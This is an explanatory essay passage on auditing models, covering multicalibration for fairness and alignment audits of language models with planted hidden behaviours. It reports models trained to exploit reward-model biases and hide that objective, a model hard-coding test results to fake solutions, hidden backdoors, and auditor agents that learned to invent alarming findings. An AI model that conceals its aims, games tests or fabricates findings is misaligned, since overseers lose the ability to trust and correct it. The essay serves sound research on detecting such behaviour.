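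Whether this is fair to people depends on why the groups differ. Suppose everyone in the blue and green example is equally likely to repay a loan. A model with a separate score for each combination of sex and colour would then have to give everyone the same score, and the bank would have no reason to accept only blue men and green women. If blue women repaid less often, perhaps because of earlier discrimination, multicalibration would require the model to give them lower scores. Requiring equal false positive rates would limit how differently the bank could treat people who would have repaid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite proofs that, except in special cases, a score calibrated for two groups can't have the same average in both groups among repayers and also among defaulters.

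### What the guarantee costs

Learning a multicalibrated model is again as hard as weak agnostic learning, so there is no fast method that works for every rich family. It also takes more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how much more. For a total calibration error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each group, weighted by the group's size, about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples are both necessary and sufficient, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for calibration without groups. If we ignore constants and slowly growing factors, the numbers are:

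| Permitted error $\varepsilon$ | Calibration | Multicalibration | Guarantee for the original algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 trillion |

The last column shows how much the theory has improved since the original paper. The number of examples needed again depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, but a short list that stays fixed as $\varepsilon$ shrinks needs only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Predicting something more complicated than an average takes more data. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), some statistics that involve two or three levels need about $1/\varepsilon^4$ or $1/\varepsilon^5$ examples.

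A family may also be too large to list. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies programs that can only call a learning procedure, which returns the rule that best fits some data. These programs can still reach the guarantee but may need more examples than a program that goes through the whole family.

The same paper shows that, for some families, a program can train a multicalibrated model efficiently, but no efficient program can estimate how far a given model is from being multicalibrated (unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false). So a certifier, who has to check a model somebody else built, can face a harder task than the builder. A stricter version of multicalibration is easier to check for these families. A model that passes also meets the ordinary standard, but one that fails might still meet it.

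Companies have been slow to adopt multicalibration. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, blame this partly on the need to define every group by hand. Their program, developed at Meta, needs only a list of attributes. It trains decision trees to correct a model's predictions and includes those predictions as inputs, so the trees can find regions where particular predictions are wrong. It repeats this until the corrections no longer improve the predictions on data it has set aside.

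Meta uses the program in hundreds of models. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. This is good evidence that multicalibration is practical and can make a model more accurate, but weaker evidence about rare groups. The program stops when average performance across everyone no longer improves, and it avoids corrections based on very little data. Both are sensible ways to avoid fitting noise, but they also mean the program may never correct an error that affects only a handful of people.

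### Groups outside the family

Multicalibration protects only the groups in the family, which is often small in practice. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that experiments with one leading method used at most three attributes (ethnicity, gender and type of insurance), giving 14 to 28 combinations. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) tries to address this by looking for groups that the model has implicitly learned to distinguish.

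The family of subgroups can't include every possible set of people. Kearns and colleagues point out that one such set is exactly the people a model gets wrong, so every imperfect model would count as unfair. The auditor therefore has to decide which descriptions of subgroups to allow, and Kearns and colleagues' method allows only those that use protected attributes. If a bank's model mistreats women who live in a certain district, and district isn't one of these attributes, the audit may show only a small difference between women and men.

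A guarantee about predictions also depends on the outcomes in the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address discrimination that arises while a model learns and leave aside biases already in the data. If the recorded outcomes are the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, a multicalibrated model will predict those decisions accurately for every group.

Finally, an audit can't find a pattern that depends on something its data don't record. Suppose the data on the blue and green people had no column for sex. The acceptance rate would be 50% for both colours, and no amount of computing power or extra data of the same kind would reveal that the classifier rejects all blue women and all green men. The auditor would have to think of sex as a possible factor and collect that information. Even recording a factor doesn't help if everyone in the sample has the same value for it, which is one reason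 explanations that fit one dataset can fail on another.

People can also hide a behaviour on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can detect some of these planted behaviours.

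## Auditing language models with planted biases

Researchers who plant a bias in a model can count how often auditors miss it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with tags and blurs in image classifiers. In a language model, researchers can plant something more complicated, such as a general tendency that shows up in dozens of unrelated habits.

### A model trained to please its scorer

Companies usually turn a language model into a chatbot using a second model, called a reward model. People rate some of the chatbot's answers, the reward model learns to predict these ratings, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has flaws, the chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of helping its users. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to do this and asked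 four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The researchers first invented 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and lower scores to answers that advise people to see a doctor. A language model wrote fake articles, memos and research abstracts about these biases, and the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the biases and left the other five out of this stage.

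The model began to exploit those five as well. In another test, the researchers put several news articles into the prompt, one of which reported a newly invented reward-model bias, such as a preference for text formatted as computer code, and then asked about a different article. The model often applied the new bias in its answer, and did so more often than when the article attributed the same preference to another group, such as mathematicians. So beyond the 47 specific habits, it had learned a general one of doing whatever it has read that reward models rate highly.

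The researchers also trained the model to hide this objective. One of the 52 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit such biases might affect the chatbot. Part of the training used prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective.

### Four teams look for the cause

The teams knew nothing about this. They had about a day to look for anything worrying. The organisers would then point out one strange behaviour and ask for its cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. The behaviour was that the model tended to end poems with a stanza about the poem itself, which was one of the five biases that the researchers had never rewarded. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to the supposed biases of reward models and identify more than 90% of those biases.

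Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, in which about one text in 10,000 was a fake document. The fourth team, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model text and read its replies. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the invented biases:

| Team | Access | How it made the discovery | Hours | Total person-hours |
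|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Text in, text out | Never made it | 14+ | 70+ |

One person on Team 1 made the discovery by giving the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and examining the features it activated. After going through nearly 200 features, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on the fake documents in the training data.

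Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer so that the model has to continue it. They began the answer like a private note about what not to mention and collected hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and a fictional Oxford study, and the team planned to search the training data for these terms. Before doing so, they searched for an invented person's name that they had seen elsewhere in the data and found a fake document. This worked because the language model that wrote the fake documents kept reusing the same names, which is unlikely to help in a real audit.

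Team 4 found less than 15% of the behaviours and never worked out the cause. They noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. But without the training data, they couldn't rule out that somebody had trained the model to do each strange thing separately.

Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them, so its result did not depend on looking inside the model. The clearest difference between Team 3 and Team 4 is access to the training data. Even that comparison is rough, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and experience.

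### How much the autoencoders helped

The fastest team, which finished in 90 minutes, used a sparse autoencoder. The organisers had originally planned only one team with autoencoders, but they split it in two after one member, working in New York, solved the task before most of the others in California were awake. The 90 minutes are therefore the time of whichever member happened to be quickest. The rest of the group needed three times as many person-hours as the team without autoencoders.

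Marks and colleagues later found that a method needing much less compute would also have worked. They used a small, separate language model to search the training data for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and the 20th closest match was a fake document. This search doesn't involve the audited model, so Team 1's result doesn't show that the autoencoder had uncovered hidden knowledge.

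In other cases the autoencoder did better than the search. When the input was a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, with no mention of AI, similarity search usually failed, but the feature for reward-model biases still became active. Two such features were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the model's turn, whatever the user had asked. That is better evidence of hidden knowledge, but the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and an auditor might not have thought to look there.

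The secrecy training covered only what the model wrote as a chatbot. When the researchers gave it plain text about "the assistant" to continue, outside the chat format, 57 of 500 continuations revealed important information about the biases.

People can't play an auditing game twice with the same model, because they know the answer after the first round. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a copy of the model so that others can test their tools on it. Another solution is to replace the human teams with an AI agent, which can start every audit without memory of the last one.

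### Fifty-six models and an automatic auditor

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain situations, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They also trained the models to hide the behaviour, using either a milder or a stricter method. The milder method trains the model on good answers to questions that had previously exposed the behaviour, and the stricter one also penalises the answers that gave it away. Combining these options gives four models for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

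The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model for a while and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. If another language model judged any of the ten to be right, the audit counted as a success. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools, so most of the figures below are averages over 896 audits:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
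|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, writing the user's turn or prefilling, with prompts by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts by a second model | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with many prompts by a second model | 53.2% |
| Plain-text continuation, with many prompts by a second model | 58.0% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

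The three best tools make the model write something other than a normal answer, without looking inside it. A second language model supplies a large variety of prompts. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the same techniques didn't help, partly because it hardly used them. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

Tools that read or change a model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, those trained on documents with the milder secrecy training. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same secrecy training, and they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on models with the stricter secrecy training.

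How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter secrecy training. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Plain-text continuation ranked first mostly because it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. This is to be expected, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them.

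The results also varied greatly between behaviours. The table compares ordinary chat with some of the other tools. One of these, Petri, is an existing program that puts a model through prepared scenarios and gives the agent the most suspicious transcripts. The last row covers only one model, which was trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training.

| Planted behaviour | Ordinary chat | With another tool |
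|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that might help someone harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 (sparse autoencoder), 15 of 16 (plain-text continuation with many prompts) |

With Petri's transcripts, the agent was worse at finding the first behaviour because it relied on them and asked fewer questions of its own. The tool for honesty distracted the agent even more, because it made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

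The agent often failed to use even accurate information. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was very close to the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A better agent might get more out of the same tools, so the low scores for tools that look inside a model partly reflect the ability of the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5.

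### Training auditors without teaching them to invent problems

AuditBench's rule is generous because it doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A company that received ten guesses about what is wrong with its model would have to investigate all of them.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to be a better auditor. They planted behaviours by describing them in hidden instructions to the audited model. When they rewarded the auditor for alarming findings or for naming the behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. But to keep false alarms rare, they also had to train the auditor on models with nothing planted in them, which made up half of the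 training in the best version.

This auditor learned to run controlled experiments, varying one scenario after another instead of pressing the model to confess. Its audits scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor also improved on AuditBench, where the behaviours are planted in the models' weights rather than in their instructions.

Tools for looking inside models have improved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activations from those sentences. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than other agents in an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which no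 team had managed in the 2025 game.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A programmer checking a new version of a program usually starts with the lines that have changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, to find problems that nobody has thought to test for. Auditors can do this whenever they have both a model and the version it came from, for example when a bank fine-tunes an open model, meaning it trains the model further, on its own letters.

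AuditBench shows why the change can be much smaller than the model. The researchers left the original weights alone and trained a small addition to them. For a table of weights $W$, the new table is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only 64 columns and $A$ only 64 rows. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights, but $B$ and $A$ together contain only about one million. Everything the model learned about the planted behaviour has to fit into such additions, while $W$ also holds what it knows about grammar, geography and everything else.

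The effect of fine-tuning can be visible in a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on random text before and after fine-tuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they added the difference from just the first few word fragments to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

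Shone and Dunlap made the comparison neuron by neuron. Fine-tuning doesn't add or remove neurons, so every neuron in the new model has a counterpart in the old one. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which means that an auditor can start from descriptions of the original neurons and concentrate on those that changed. They tried this on three kinds of planted behaviour:

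- backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a secret trigger
- broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from training on a narrow task
- traits that one model passes on to another through data that seem unrelated to them

In each case, they looked for the neurons behind the trained behaviour and used them to build auditing methods that start from the weights. They report that these methods help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

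The same comparison works with the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes OpenAI's earlier work on a model that fine-tuning had caused to misbehave. The first step was to select the features whose activations differed most before and after fine-tuning, so that people could examine a short list instead of the whole dictionary.

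Comparison doesn't always work. Marks and colleagues briefly tried a version of it on their own model after the game and found it ineffective, though they didn't study it closely enough to be confident. It also can explain only what has changed. Suppose an open model already scores loan letters from women six points lower than similar letters from men, and the bank's fine-tuning widens the gap to ten. The comparison can account for the four points the bank added, but not the original six, which are in both models and cancel out.

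### From planted biases to natural ones

Most biases that matter to an auditor are more like the six points than the four. A model may absorb them throughout training from millions of texts, none of which states them. A planted behaviour usually comes from a small, uniform set of examples at the end of training. In the 2025 game, the training data contained documents that spelled out the answer, and all three successful teams found it by locating those documents. Minder's results suggest that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, so methods that detect these traces may do worse on biases with more diffuse origins.

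Planted biases are in one respect harder to find than ordinary ones, because the models are trained to conceal them. An ordinary model that prefers men's letters has had no such training, so comparing its scores for men and women may be enough to reveal the preference. The secrecy training in these experiments imitates a more capable model that hides its aims, but nobody knows how closely.

The auditors in the game and in AuditBench also knew that there was something to find, so it was reasonable for them to keep looking after several failures and to treat any odd answer as a clue. With an ordinary model, the same persistence can lead to false alarms, as it did for Rosu and Wang's first auditors.

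If the auditor finds nothing, we learn little. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a hidden bias, and that an auditor detects such a bias with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. After an audit without findings, the probability that the model has the bias is

$$\frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

At AuditBench's success rate for ordinary chat, $d = 0.355$, the probability falls only from 50% to 39%. It falls to 30% with the best tool and to 44% at the average rate for the hardest models. These figures also assume that natural biases are as easy to find as planted ones.

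Repeating the audit helps less than it seems to, because the agent finds some behaviours nearly always and others almost never. If every audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, 16 audits would all miss a bias less than once in a thousand times. But ordinary chat succeeded in only one of 16 attempts on the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. At that rate, another 16 audits would have about a 36% chance of all missing the behaviour.

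The usual defence of planted biases is that they let researchers compare methods, even if the success rates don't carry over. Neel Nanda made this point in a comment on the forum post where Marks and colleagues presented their game. He called such games one of the best ways so far to test how useful different techniques are. When the right answer isn't known, a method that produces plausible stories can look as good as one that finds real problems.

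I think that defence is right about bad tools.

A tool that lowers the success rate on planted behaviours, as the one for honesty did, is unlikely to do better on biases that leave fainter traces. The ranking of good tools is less certain, because it changed with how the researchers planted the behaviour, and the tools hardly differed on the hardest models. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing every tool on models trained in many ways.

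Some evidence now comes from behaviour that nobody planted. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions of activations to find cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed these cases with other methods. The second part of the 2025 game, with the strange poems, was meant to test the kind of diagnosis Lindsey's team now does after real incidents. But the three successful teams didn't need the poems, because they had already found the fake documents.
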